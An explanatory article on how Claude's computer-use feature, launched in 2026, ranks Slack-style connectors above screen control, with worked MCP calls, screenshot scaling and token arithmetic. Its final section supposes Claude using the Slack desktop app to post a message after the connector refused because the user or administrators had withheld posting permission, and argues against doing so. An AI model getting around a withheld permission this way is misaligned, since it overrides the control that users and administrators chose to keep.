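# Connectors first, screen control last: how Claude uses a computer since March 2026

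## What Anthropic launched in March 2026

Claude is an AI assistant from Anthropic, an American company that develops large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to write their own). On 23 March 2026, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a customer's Mac by opening applications, moving the pointer, clicking and typing. Under Anthropic's rule for this ability, Claude should first look for a connector, a direct link to a service such as Slack or Google Calendar, and use the mouse and keyboard only when it has no more precise option.

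Whether that is a good rule depends on how the two routes work, how often each fails, which software each can reach, and what damage an attacker or a mistake could cause on each.

### Agents, connectors and screens

Anthropic added the new ability to two products, both of which are agents. An agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last one. For example, an agent can rename two hundred files for a user, while a chatbot would explain how to do it.

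Claude Code is the older of the two. Anthropic's *Using Claude Code with your Team or Enterprise plan* describes it as a command line tool to which programmers can delegate complex coding tasks. A command-line interface (CLI) lets people control software by typing commands. Programmers no longer have to use one, because Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers, now includes Claude Code. Anthropic recommends opening it there.

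Claude Cowork brings the same kind of agent to office work. Anthropic had noticed developers using Claude Code for far more than coding, according to DevOps.com's *Claude Code Can Now Run Your Desktop*. The company released Cowork to Mac users on its Max plan on 12 January 2026 and added the cheaper Pro plan four days later, according to its *Release notes* (2026). A user gives Claude access to a folder and tells it in plain language what to do. The examples in Ars Technica's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Code-like for general computing* (2026) include filling out an expense report from a folder of receipt photos and tidying a desktop.

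One of the two ways an agent of this kind can reach other software is through an API, an interface that lets one program get data from another or trigger actions in it by sending structured requests, without using a screen. For instance, a calendar's API might return a list of all the events on a requested date. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for describing an app or service's operations to a model and receiving the model's calls to them. An MCP server is the program that handles both tasks. A connector is an MCP server with a graphical setup, so that people who do not write code can add one.

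A connector can do only what its makers built it to do. Until July 2026, Claude could use the Microsoft 365 connector to search and read but not to change anything. On 7 July, Anthropic added the ability to send email, manage calendar events and create files, but left Teams, Microsoft's chat program, read-only.

Claude can also operate software through its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, menus and buttons made for people. This is screen control, which Anthropic calls "computer use". Claude takes a screenshot, works out where to click or what to type, acts with the mouse or keyboard, and then takes another screenshot. The software's maker doesn't have to do anything to support this, so in principle it works with any program a person can use, including those without a connector.

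### The launch

Anthropic first offered screen control in October 2024, as a public beta for developers, who had to build their own programs around it. Anthropic's *Developing computer use* presented it as a break with earlier practice, in which developers "made tools fit the model" by producing special environments and tools. With screen control, the model could instead fit the tools by using existing software as a person would. A connector is a tool that fits the model, so the March 2026 rule puts first the kind of tool that Anthropic had contrasted with screen control seventeen months earlier.

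Shortly before the launch, on 17 February 2026, Anthropic released a new model, described in its *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, that was better at using computers, and made it the default in Cowork for Pro subscribers. Anthropic had also recently bought Vercept AI, a startup that worked on AI computer control. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control of your* (2026), the new feature is partly based on Vercept's technology, and Vercept co-founder Kiana Ehsani said the team shipped its first product less than four weeks after joining Anthropic.

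According to Anthropic's announcement, *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), Claude "will reach for the most precise tool first", starting with connectors. If no connector exists, Claude can control the browser, mouse, keyboard and screen directly after asking the user's permission. Anthropic's help pages add that Claude tries the browser before the rest of the desktop.

Only individual subscribers could use the feature at first. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude can now control your Mac, escalating the fight to build* lists launch-day prices starting at $17 a month for Pro and of $100 or $200 a month for Max. Anthropic labelled the feature a research preview, meaning it was releasing the feature unfinished to learn where it worked and where it fell short. Users had to switch it on in the desktop app's settings and keep the computer awake and the app running.

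The feature also ran only on Macs at launch. Anthropic later added Windows to the text on its site. The company's 23 March post on X, which ForkLog (2026) reproduced, included the words "macOS only", and launch-day reports such as Engadget's *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer* and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Claude gets computer use capabilities in preview* (2026) mention the same restriction.

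Anthropic acknowledged that working through the screen is slower than using a direct integration and that complex tasks sometimes need a second try. It advised people to start with apps they trust and to keep sensitive data out of Claude's reach. The weaknesses give some support to the rule that an agent should use the screen only when no connector will do, but Anthropic published no measurements of either route with the announcement. In a help page, *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, it wrote that fetching messages through the Slack connector takes seconds, while finding them on the screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often. That is plausible, but it is a vendor's description of its own product and includes no measurements.

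### Dispatch

Anthropic tied the launch closely to Dispatch, a Cowork feature that lets users assign Claude computer tasks from their phones. Anthropic had released Dispatch six days earlier, on 17 March, to Max subscribers first and to Pro subscribers over the next two days. According to VentureBeat, a user pairs a phone and a Mac by scanning a QR code, then has one continuous conversation with Claude across both. On 23 March Anthropic extended Dispatch to Claude Code.

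Screen control makes Dispatch more useful because someone on a train cannot click a button on their computer when the agent gets stuck. The agent must either have a connector for the job or press the button itself. Anthropic suggested having Claude prepare a morning briefing during the commute, or change code in an editor, run the tests and submit the result for review. ForkLog described another example, in which a user running late for a meeting asked Claude to export a presentation as a PDF and attach it to the invitation.

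John Voorhees of MacStories, a publication about Apple products, tried Dispatch on launch day and called it "slow and about a 50/50 shot whether what you try will work". According to VentureBeat, six of his 12 requests worked. Claude found a screenshot on the Mac, summarised a note and an email, and added a link to a Notion database. It could not open the Shortcuts app, send a screenshot by iMessage or list the open Terminal sessions.

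VentureBeat put this figure under a heading about how often "computer use" works, which it does not show. Voorhees was testing Dispatch, in which Claude may use connectors, files and scripts as well as the screen. One failure was an authorisation error with the to-do service Todoist, and another involved AppleScript, Apple's scripting language for automating programs. Because the test covered only a dozen requests by one person, spread over several routes, it gives some indication of how rough the product was in March but very little evidence about screen control in particular.

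Anthropic's documentation long listed Dispatch as available only on Pro and Max. But according to *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from the security vendor Harmonic Security, Dispatch appeared in the desktop app on a Team plan on 10 September 2026.

### From Mac preview to business beta

On 30 March, a week after the launch, Anthropic added screen control to the command-line version of Claude Code, again as a research preview for Pro and Max subscribers on macOS. Most of the uses listed in The Tech Outlook's *Computer use feature now available in Claude Code CLI* (2026) are for programming. For example, Claude writes a small Mac application, launches it and clicks through every control to check that it works. Other uses involve design tools or proprietary apps that have no CLI or API.

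Programmers turn the feature on there through a built-in MCP server named "computer-use", which is a little surprising because connectors use the same protocol. Through a connector, the model calls an operation that the service supports, such as sending a message. The computer-use server instead gives the model a picture of the screen and the means to click on it.

Screen control reached Windows on 3 April, eleven days after the Mac, according to The Decoder. Felix Rieseberg, an engineering lead at Anthropic, had told users at launch to expect it in the coming weeks, according to iClarified's *Claude Can Now Control Your Mac Using Your Mouse, Keyboard, and Screen* (2026). On 9 April Anthropic declared Cowork generally available on both systems, but in the autumn it was still calling screen control a beta.

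The developer version of computer use has moved faster, and the shared name causes some confusion. Claude Marketplaces' *Computer use, Skills API, and Files API go generally available* (2026), a newsletter of 24 August, reported that computer use had left beta on the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for companies that build their own products on Claude. *Anthropic Expands Claude Computer Use With Browser Access, Skills and File Storage* (Mboizi, 2026) also described it as production-ready. Developers used to mark their requests with a beta header, but Anthropic's current documentation, *Computer use tool*, says they no longer need to. The feature's status inside Cowork and Claude Code did not change.

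The largest practical change for users of those products came at the start of September. Before then, at least in the command-line version, Claude hid a user's other apps while it worked, so the two had to take turns. Now both can use the Mac at once, as Gangwar (2026) explained in *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously*. Claude works in background windows, leaves the pointer alone and waits if the user is typing. When a task needs the full screen, it asks for permission once per session. This requires macOS 15 or later, and people who prefer the old behaviour can choose "Full control" in the settings. IT之家's *Anthropic升级Claude Code/Cowork，可后台操控用户Mac* (2026) adds that the Linux desktop app, which was in beta, had no screen control at that date.

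Anthropic has also put a browser inside the desktop app. It needs no extension and is separate from the user's own tabs and logins, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*. Claude can now use it for many web tasks that would otherwise need the user's own Chrome or control of the whole screen.

From 7 July Anthropic let people start Cowork sessions from the web and from phones and run them on its own servers, so that work continues after a laptop closes. Screen control still needs a desktop, however. Aubard's *Claude peut cliquer dans les applications du salarié* (2026) pointed out that the computer linked to the conversation carries out the clicks, whatever device the request comes from. On 16 September Anthropic began to merge Cowork with ordinary chat, and its *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* introduced the merged version to Pro and Max subscribers. Large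 companies received it in October (Anthropic, *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise*, 2026).

That merger mattered for the most recent extension, on 20 November 2026, when Anthropic opened the beta to its Team and Enterprise plans for organisations. Until then, only individual subscribers on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans had screen control. Aubard and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Brings Claude Computer Use to Business Plans*, both take the date from the company's release notes. Older copies of Anthropic's help page, which exclude Team and Enterprise, are out of date on this point. Screen control is now available on every paid plan, on macOS and Windows.

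For organisations, the rollout is gradual, and screen control is off until an owner of the organisation's account turns it on. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, it works only in the merged version, not in tasks started with the older "Cowork" option. Some customers cannot enable it at all. According to Faisal, these include organisations whose accounts Anthropic has configured for HIPAA, the American law on health data, and those with settings for schools. Anthropic planned to switch Team organisations to the merged version on 1 December unless an owner chose otherwise, but that switch does not turn on screen control.

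## One task done both ways: a connector call and a screen action

Suppose a user asks Claude to find the Slack message where a colleague, Dana, suggested visiting a venue on Thursday, and to reply that Thursday works. Claude can do this with two calls to the Slack connector, or with a series of screenshots, clicks and keystrokes in Slack's window.

### Through the connector

Claude contacts Slack only through the Claude app, which is the client in MCP's terms. The app sends requests to an MCP server that Slack runs.

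The app first sends the server a `tools/list` request to find out which tools it offers. A tool is one operation that a model can call, such as sending a message. According to *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, each tool in the reply has a unique name, a plain-language description and an input schema. The schema lists the tool's arguments, their types (text, a number, true or false) and which of them are required. The app passes these definitions to Claude along with the user's request, and Claude picks the tool. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

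To find Dana's message, Claude picks a search tool and fills in its arguments. The app then sends a call like this one, which is simplified and uses made-up names for the tool and its arguments:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_messages",
    "arguments": { "query": "venue Thursday", "from": "Dana" }
  }
}
```

Before searching, the server checks what the user has allowed. When the user first connected Slack, Slack showed a consent page and then issued an access token, a string of characters that stands for the user's permission. Under the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the client sends this token with requests it makes on the user's behalf. In a code sample for developers, Slack puts the token in a header, separate from the conversation text.

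Each token carries narrow permissions called scopes. Slack has four scopes for searching messages, which cover public channels, private channels, group conversations and one-to-one conversations. Reading a thread requires other scopes, and sending a message requires one named `chat:write`.

If the token covers the search, the server returns a result along these lines:

```json
{
  "isError": false,
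  "structuredContent": {
    "messages": [
      {
        "author": "Dana",
        "text": "Could we visit the venue on Thursday?",
        "channel_id": "C042",
        "message_id": "1187"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Claude gets the message as text, with its author and location in separate, labelled fields. It doesn't have to work out where one message ends and the next begins, or whether a name belongs to the author or to someone the author mentioned. It can now send the reply:

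```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_message",
    "arguments": {
      "channel_id": "C042",
      "reply_to": "1187",
      "text": "Thursday works for me."
    }
  }
}
```

Claude has to copy the channel and message identifiers from the search result into the reply because the second call has no built-in link to the first. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that the July 2026 revision removed sessions and the opening handshake from the protocol, so each request now stands alone. In the specification's shopping basket example, one call creates the basket and returns an identifier, which the model must include every time it adds an item. This route avoids misplaced clicks, but Claude can still copy the wrong identifier. If the search returns two messages from Dana, for example, that mistake would send the reply to the wrong thread.

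### What the Slack connector cannot do

The operations Slack lists include searching, reading channels and threads, and sending, scheduling and drafting messages. Claude can also add reactions, create channels, upload files, and work with canvases and lists, which are Slack's shared documents and tables. The list has no operation for editing or deleting a message. If Claude misspells the venue's name in its reply, it can send a correction through the connector but can't use the connector to fix the original. A person could fix it from a menu in Slack, and Claude could do the same through the screen.

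In May, Slack (2026) added five operations to the list, including creating channels, reading files and adding emoji reactions. Before that, Claude could not have answered Dana with a thumbs-up through Slack's server, although any Slack user could add one with a couple of clicks.

The user's permissions can narrow the list further. For example, someone might let Claude search Slack but not post there. The Model Context Protocol allows the server either to leave out the tools that the user's token does not cover or to refuse calls to them. According to WorkOS, a company that sells login and authorisation software, the refusal is an error labelled "insufficient_scope" that includes the name of the missing permission, so the client can request it mid-task. Slack also lets a workspace's administrators decide which MCP clients may connect.

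Slack also limits how often a client can call each operation. It allows at least 50 thread reads a minute, for example, and at least 20 searches for users. The same limits apply to programs that use Slack's API directly. The limits don't affect a single reply, but they could slow a job that involves hundreds of conversations.

### The space that tool definitions take up

A model can take only a limited amount of material into account at one time. This material is called its context, and it includes the user's request, earlier messages, tool definitions and the results of calls. Developers measure context in tokens, units of text that are typically a short word or part of a longer one, and they pay for Claude by the token.

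A tool definition in the context takes up space whether or not Claude uses the tool. According to Anthropic, its own set of 17 screen-control actions adds about 4,500 tokens to a request, including some general instructions on using tools, or about 265 tokens per action. Slack's table of rate limits has 20 entries, some of which cover more than one tool, so it covers at least 20 tools. If Slack's definitions were about as long as Anthropic's, they would add at least 5,300 tokens, and ten connectors of that size would add more than 50,000 before the user typed anything. This estimate is rough, because each connector's maker decides how much to write in its definitions.

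Caching reduces the work of sending the definitions, but cached definitions still occupy the context. A client can keep a copy of the tool list for a period the server sets (five minutes in the specification's example). The specification also asks servers to list their tools in the same order each time, because a model provider can reuse its earlier processing only if the beginning of the request has not changed.

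Loading tool definitions on demand saves context space. Claude starts with a way to search for tools instead of the full set of definitions. It looks for a tool that can search Slack messages, and the matching definitions are then loaded into its context. Anthropic's developer platform has a setting for this, `defer_loading`, which also works with the screen-control tools but is off for them by default. For the reply to Dana, loading on demand adds a step at the start, but Claude then needs only a few definitions instead of twenty or more.

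### Through the screen

Now suppose the user has not connected Slack and Claude has to use the Slack desktop app. (According to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, Claude can view a browser through screen control but cannot click or type in it, so Slack's website would not do.)

Anthropic's developer documentation describes the mechanics in the most detail. The current version of its computer use tool, whose name includes the date 1 August 2026, gives Claude 17 actions. One takes a screenshot of the whole display, and another zooms in to capture part of it at full resolution. Most of the others move the pointer, click, drag or scroll. Claude can also type text, press a key or hold it down, check the pointer's position, and wait for up to 300 seconds.

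None of these actions is specific to messages or channels. The closest equivalent to the connector's "send message" is typing text wherever the keyboard focus is and pressing Return. Anthropic has built the format of the 17 actions into the model, so developers don't write a schema for them.

As with the connector, Claude only writes the request, and another program carries it out. Developers have to supply that program, but in Cowork and Claude Code it is part of Anthropic's software. On a Mac, the program needs the Screen Recording system permission to take screenshots and the Accessibility permission to click and type.

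The reply to Dana might go like this:

1. Claude asks for a screenshot, finds the Slack window in it and locates the search field.
2. It clicks on the field, types "venue Thursday", presses Return and asks for a new screenshot.
3. It looks through the results for Dana's name. If the text is too small to read, it zooms in on that part of the screen.
4. It clicks on the right result and takes a screenshot to check that Slack has opened the conversation at that message.
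5. It moves the pointer over the message so that a row of small icons appears, takes a screenshot to find the one for replying, clicks on it and takes another screenshot.
6. It clicks in the reply box, types the reply, presses Return and takes a last screenshot.

That makes six screenshots, plus one zoomed image. A missed click, a pop-up window or a reworded search could easily bring the total to ten.

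Claude can return a short sequence of actions, such as the four in step 2, in a single response. Anthropic calls this a batch action. The program runs the actions in order. If one fails, it stops and reports to Claude which actions succeeded, which one failed and which it did not attempt. Claude usually ends a batch with a screenshot so that it can see the result before planning its next move.

Anthropic says dropdown menus and scrollbars are tricky for Claude to operate and suggests using keyboard shortcuts instead. A shortcut would also help in step 2, since Claude could open Slack's search without having to aim a click.

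### From the screenshot to the click

Claude indicates where to click by giving the distances in pixels from the left and top edges of the screenshot. The screenshot is usually smaller than the screen, so the program has to convert these distances before it clicks.

Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* gives the example of a 16-inch MacBook Pro with a 3456×2234-pixel screen. Claude Code reduces each screenshot to about 1372×887, shrinking both dimensions by a factor of 2.52. If Claude chooses the point (400, 300) in the screenshot, Claude Code multiplies both coordinates by 2.52 to get a point near (1008, 756) on the screen.

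High-resolution Macs require one more conversion. macOS places the pointer on a grid whose units are two pixels wide, so (1008, 756) becomes (504, 378). Without this step, the click would land twice as far from the top left corner as Claude intended. Anthropic says a scaling error of this kind is the usual cause when clicks always miss in the same direction.

The size of 1372×887 follows from the way Claude processes images. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, Claude divides an image into patches of 28×28 pixels, and each patch counts as one token. An image therefore costs

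⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉ tokens,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* adds the rule for shrinking an image that is too big. Claude uses the largest version with the same proportions that satisfies two limits, one on the length of each side and one on the number of tokens. For models before Claude 4.7, the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. An image 1372 pixels wide has exactly 49 columns of patches, and one 887 pixels high has 32 rows. Multiplying them gives 1,568 tokens, exactly the maximum. One more pixel of width would start a fiftieth column and bring the total to 1,600.

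Shrinking the screen from about 7.7 million pixels to a screenshot of about 1.2 million loses a lot of detail. A button 16 pixels wide on the screen is only about 6 pixels wide in the screenshot, so Claude has to click within about 3 pixels of its centre. A click that is off by 4 pixels in the screenshot lands about 10 pixels from the centre on the real screen, outside the button.

The icons in step 5 are difficult targets because they are small, close together and similar. Zooming in can show Claude which icon is which, but Claude must still give its click position in the coordinates of the full screenshot, so it has to convert the position from the enlarged image. In Claude Code, users cannot change the size of the screenshots. If text or controls are too small for Claude to read, Anthropic advises enlarging them in the app itself.

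Models from Claude 4.7 onwards can take in more detail, with limits of 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens. By the same rule, the MacBook's screen would shrink only to about 2383×1540, and the 16-pixel button would still be 11 pixels wide. Each screenshot would then use 4,730 tokens, three times as many. The size Anthropic gives for Claude Code matches the older, lower limit.

Developers have to shrink the screenshots themselves, because Anthropic's current tool rejects any that exceed the model's limits instead of resizing them. This is less convenient, but it protects against converting coordinates with the wrong scale factor. Anthropic's usual method reduces a 1920×1080 screenshot to 1456×819, but a developer who considered only the limit on the longer side would expect 1568×882. If Claude chose a point 1,000 pixels from the left in the smaller image, the click would then land about 94 pixels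 from the target.

### Tokens over ten steps

A 1372×887 screenshot uses 1,568 tokens, within the 1,000 to 1,800 that Anthropic gives for typical screenshots. If the reply to Dana takes ten screenshots, they add 15,680 tokens to the context, about as much as 12,000 words of English text. The definitions of the 17 actions add another 4,500 tokens.

The two connector results in this example would probably total a few hundred tokens at most. But one of the Slack connector's operations can return a channel's complete message history, which for a busy channel could take far more tokens than ten screenshots.

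The model also has to process most of the screenshots more than once. According to Anthropic, a program resends the whole conversation each time it calls Claude. The request after the first screenshot contains one picture, the next contains two, and so on up to ten, for a total of 55 pictures, or 86,240 tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, the pictures would cost a developer about 34 cents without caching. Caching lowers the price of the repeated part, so the cost should be well below that.

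Longer tasks produce many screenshots. Once a request contains more than 20 images, Anthropic applies a stricter limit to the size of each one. Developers can remove old screenshots to save space, but with several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, doing so in their own program also invalidates the reasoning Claude produced after the removed screenshot. Anthropic recommends having its servers clear old results instead. Either way, Claude can no longer see those screenshots. If it needs the exact wording of Dana's message from early in the task, it has to rely on what it wrote down at the time or find the message again.

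### Sharing one computer

Several Claude sessions can use the Slack connector at the same time, within Slack's rate limits, while the user keeps working. A desktop is harder to share because it normally has one pointer and one active window, so two agents clicking at once would interfere with each other.

Claude Code prevents this with a lock. According to Anthropic, a session takes the lock the first time it uses the screen. If a second session then tries to use the screen, it gets an error that names the first. The first session keeps the lock until it closes, even after finishing its task. If a user has Claude answer Dana in one session, leaves that session open and asks Claude to test an app in another, the test will fail until the user closes the first session. Pressing Esc stops Claude but does not release the lock. If the first session crashes, Claude Code detects this and frees the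 lock.

Under the "Full control" setting, the user can also interfere. If they start typing just after Claude clicks in Slack's reply box, their words could end up in the reply to Dana. Anthropic's background mode avoids this because Claude doesn't use the user's pointer or keyboard.

Even when Claude works in the background, it uses the same copy of Slack as the user. If the user switches channels after Claude takes a screenshot, Claude's next click will be based on an outdated image. Connector calls avoid this problem because they specify the channel and message.

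### How Claude finds out whether it worked

When Claude sends the reply through the connector, the result includes an `isError` field that shows whether the operation failed. The Model Context Protocol distinguishes two kinds of failure. If Claude calls a tool that does not exist or the request is malformed, the server returns a protocol error, which a model is less likely to be able to fix. If the request is valid but the operation fails, the server returns an explanation that the model can act on. In the specification's example, a travel service rejects a departure date because it is in the past, and the error message gives the current date so the model can choose another departure date and try again.

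A successful result is good evidence that Slack accepted the reply, but it does not show that Claude replied to the right message, because a reply in the wrong thread would produce the same kind of result. A successful call may also complete only part of a task. For example, uploading a file to Slack takes two steps, and the file stays invisible until the second is complete.

A screen action gives much weaker immediate feedback. After a click, the program can return "OK" even if it missed the intended button, because "OK" confirms only that it clicked. Claude has to judge the effect from the next screenshot. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests telling it to take a screenshot after every step and say whether the step succeeded before going on. Each check uses about 1,568 tokens at the screenshot size above. A screenshot taken too soon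 may still show the app before it has reacted, so Anthropic's sample code waits half a second after each click.

Weak feedback is a more serious problem when actions run in a batch. The program stops a batch if an action fails to run, but a click in the wrong place still runs. In step 6, Claude might miss the reply box and click in the box for the whole channel. The program would then type the reply and press Return, posting it for everyone in the channel to see. The screenshot at the end of the batch could show the mistake only after the message had been sent.

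The last screenshot can show the reply in place under Dana's message, much as Dana will see it. The connector's result may not show this, but Claude can make a similar check by reading the thread back with one more connector call.

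## The order in which Claude picks a tool

Claude could answer Dana through the connector or through the screen, so it needs a rule for choosing. Anthropic has published several versions of this rule. They all put connectors first and screen control last, but they differ on what comes in between.

### The order in each product

Anthropic's launch post listed two steps, the second covering both the browser and the rest of the desktop. The Cowork help page lists three, with the browser as a separate step.

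Cowork can use two browsers. According to Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, the one built into the desktop app suits web tasks that a user wants to hand over entirely, such as collecting a month's invoices from a supplier's portal. The Claude in Chrome extension lets Claude work in the user's own browser with the accounts they are signed in to. Anthropic recommends the extension for pages the user already has open, and it stays the default for people who already use it.

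Claude Code also has Bash, a program that runs typed commands. The desktop version adds a pane for running and testing iPhone apps in Apple's iOS Simulator, which Anthropic places just before screen control in the order.

| Step | Launch post | Cowork | Claude Code, command line | Claude Code, desktop app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Connector | Connector | MCP server for the service | Connector |
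| 2 | Browser or screen | Browser | Bash | Bash |
| 3 | | Screen | Claude in Chrome | Claude in Chrome |
| 4 | | | Screen | iOS Simulator pane |
| 5 | | | | Screen |

Claude can therefore use different tools for the same request in different products. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to open the iOS Simulator and tap through an app's welcome screens. In the command-line version, Claude does this with screen control. In the desktop app, the request opens the Simulator pane, which works even if the user has never turned on screen control.

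A user who sends a task from a phone through Dispatch may not know in advance which order will apply, because Dispatch either starts a Claude Code session for the task or keeps it in Cowork. Bug fixes and test runs usually go to Claude Code, while research and spreadsheets stay in Cowork.

For the first step on the command line, Anthropic specifies an MCP server "for the service", such as Slack's own. Claude in Chrome and screen control also reach Claude Code through MCP servers, so if any MCP server counted, every tool in that column except Bash would come first.

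### Precise, fast and broad

Anthropic calls this order "the most precise tool first" but doesn't define "precise". The order fits a definition in which one tool is more precise than another for a given operation if Claude can specify the action and its target more exactly and has to infer less from how things look.

A connector call names the operation and the message to reply to. A shell command is about as exact, since it names the file to change and usually prints an error if it fails. Browser tools come next. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome* explains that Claude can read the DOM, the browser's internal outline of the text, buttons and fields on a page, so it doesn't have to rely on a picture alone. With screen control, Claude has only a screenshot to read and a point on it to click. A precise call can still be wrong, for example if Claude copies the wrong message identifier.

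Anthropic calls screen control "the broadest and slowest" of Claude's options. A broader tool can reach more software, but it is often less precise, because a tool that has to work with every program can't have an operation for replying to a Slack thread. The shell, however, is both broad and precise. It can rename files, run tests or send a request to a web service's API, so the order doesn't simply run from the narrowest tool to the broadest.

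The Cowork help page doesn't clearly separate speed from precision. It says that Claude uses the most precise tool first, and a few lines later that it "typically prioritizes the fastest method". For fetching Slack messages, the connector is probably both. But suppose Slack is already open on the screen and the user asks what the last visible message means. Taking one screenshot could be quicker than finding the channel and reading its history through the connector. The fastest tool would then not be the most precise one, and Anthropic doesn't explain which Claude would use.

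Precision also doesn't explain why connectors rank above the shell. Claude can work with GitHub, where programmers store and review code, through a connector or GitHub's command-line program. Under the published order, Claude should use the connector, but Anthropic says the Claude Code feature that watches proposed code changes uses the command-line program. Anthropic's engineers made that choice, so Claude isn't breaking the rule. Still, their choice suggests that a good command-line program can do the job as well as a connector.

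### What holds the order in place

Most of the order depends on Claude preferring one tool to another. In Claude Code, Anthropic has added fixed limits on what Claude can do to each kind of app through the screen. It calls these limits tiers:

- In browsers and trading platforms, Claude can only look.
- In terminals (the windows where people type commands) and code editors, it can click and scroll but cannot type or use keyboard shortcuts.
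- In all other apps, it can click, type, drag and use shortcuts.

Users cannot change an app's tier. Anthropic describes the tiers as "steering Claude toward the dedicated tool". For example, Claude can click in a terminal window but can't type a command there, so it has to use Bash to run one. It can read a website in Safari but can't press a button on the page, so it needs a browser tool for that.

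In one of its launch examples, Anthropic suggested that Claude could make changes in a user's code editor while the user was away. Under these limits, Claude can't type in the editor's window, so it would have to edit the files directly and use the screen only to click buttons.

The tiers do much less to ensure that Claude tries connectors first. Slack's desktop app is neither a browser nor a terminal, so it falls into the tier with full control. If Claude ignored a working Slack connector and opened the app, it could click and type there once the user had approved the app. Finder, the Mac's file manager, is in the same tier, even though Bash can move files more precisely. So Anthropic enforces the preference for Bash and browser tools over the screen, but the preference for connectors, which was the main point of the rule it announced in March, depends on Claude's choice. The help page for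 Cowork lists app permissions and a blocklist but no such tiers.

Anthropic has not published how Claude chooses a tool. The preference for connectors could come from training, from written instructions sent with each request, from software that hides some tools, or from a mixture. Anthropic also has not published a test for when a connector fits a task, or any figures on how often Claude follows the order.

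Outsiders can read some of Claude's instructions in *Claude Code System Prompts*, a collection of text that the software company Piebald extracts from each release of Claude Code. In June 2026 it contained more than 500 pieces, many of which Claude Code uses only in certain environments or with certain settings. If the tool order is partly a written instruction, its wording could therefore vary between sessions. Claude's behavior may also differ from what Anthropic instructs it to do.

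### When a tool is missing

The published orders mainly cover fallbacks where Claude moves to the next tool because it doesn't have the previous one. Even for these, several common cases are unclear.

If Slack offers a connector but the user has never set it up, Claude Code probably moves on to the next step, because its documentation applies the first step only "if you have" a connector. The Cowork help page is less clear. It says Claude uses a connector that is "available", which could mean one the user has connected or one they could connect.

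It matters more to the user whether Claude suggests setting up the connector before it starts clicking. Anthropic describes this kind of offer for two of the other tools. If Claude needs the browser and Claude Code can't find the extension, the user gets a prompt to install it, at most once per session. Claude resumes the task in the browser if they install it and continues without browser tools if they decline. If a task needs screen control and the user has it switched off, Claude tells them it could do the task with the feature on.

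The help page advises users to set up connectors for the tools they use most. Anthropic also seems to have a way for Claude to suggest a connector. Piebald's list includes guidance for finding connectors with "search and suggestion tools", although that guidance is for people customising a Cowork plugin, a package of add-ons. Suggesting a connector would make sense for a service someone uses every day, but for a single message, setting one up could take longer than letting Claude use the screen.

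Without the browser extension, Claude may be unable to operate a website. Read literally, the command-line order has Claude use screen control for browser work if the user has not set up Claude in Chrome. But the tiers only allow Claude to view a browser, so it could read an online form through screen control but not fill it in. The desktop app also has a Browser pane, where Claude can read and operate external websites, but the five-step list omits it.

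A connector can also be in place but lack the operation Claude needs. For example, Claude can't correct the misspelled venue through the Slack connector. Under Claude Code's rule, Claude uses the connector for a service if the user has one. Applied strictly, that would leave the misspelling in place. Anthropic's launch post is more helpful. It describes Claude turning to the screen when it "doesn't have access to the tools it needs", which can cover a missing operation as well as a missing connector.

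The sensible reading is that Claude should choose a tool for each operation and mix tools within a task. However, when Claude switches from the connector to Slack's window, the message identifier it got from the connector is of little use, so it has to find the message again on the screen.

The operations a connector lacks can also change. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers, a connector's maker can add, change or remove tools without submitting the connector for review again, and Claude picks up the changes the next time it connects. If Slack added message editing to its connector, the right way to correct the reply would be through the connector instead of the screen, without any change to Claude.

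Another awkward case is a service with an API but no connector. Users can fill the gap themselves by adding an MCP server through a settings file or by creating a custom connector. If they do neither, Claude Code could still write a short script that calls the API from Bash, provided the user has given it credentials. Anthropic lists Bash for tasks that are "a shell command" but doesn't specify whether that covers tasks Claude could turn into one. Its description of the last step suggests that it might, because it reserves screen control for things that nothing else can reach, including proprietary tools without an API. The Cowork order has no shell step, so Claude would go to the browser next there.

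Sometimes the user wants a less precise tool. A designer might ask Claude to send a test message through Slack's window to see how it looks, which a connector call wouldn't show. Anthropic's rule for browsers is that Claude uses the preferred one unless the user asks for the other, but it has published no equivalent rule for users who ask for screen control when a connector would work. In Claude Code, the tiers would override the request if it involved typing in a terminal or clicking in a browser. Elsewhere, following the user's instruction seems right, because the order is a default for people who care more about the result than how Claude gets it.

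Anthropic's advice allows for such preferences. Its examples for Claude in Chrome include working through an inbox, although Cowork has connectors for Gmail and Microsoft 365. A user may want to watch Claude handle their email in the browser, even if a connector would be faster.

### When a tool fails

The published orders specify which tool Claude should try first, but not whether it should try the next one when an available tool returns an error.

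Suppose the Slack connector can't post the reply to Dana because Claude isn't authorised. Claude could probably still post it through the Slack app, where the user is already signed in. Whether it should depends on why it isn't authorised. If the access token has expired, the user can sign in again and Claude can carry on with the connector. But if the user chose to let Claude search Slack but not post, typing the message into the app would get around that decision. The same applies if the workspace's administrators have blocked the connector.

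When Claude is refused a permission, it should stop and ask, even if the user has approved the Slack app for screen control. The user might have approved the app only so that Claude could read something.

A request to sign in halfway through a task can be part of a connector's normal operation. Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation* describes an option called lazy authentication, which connector makers can use to make public tools available immediately and require sign-in only when Claude calls a protected one. If Claude treated that request as a failure and switched to controlling the screen, it would abandon a working connector.

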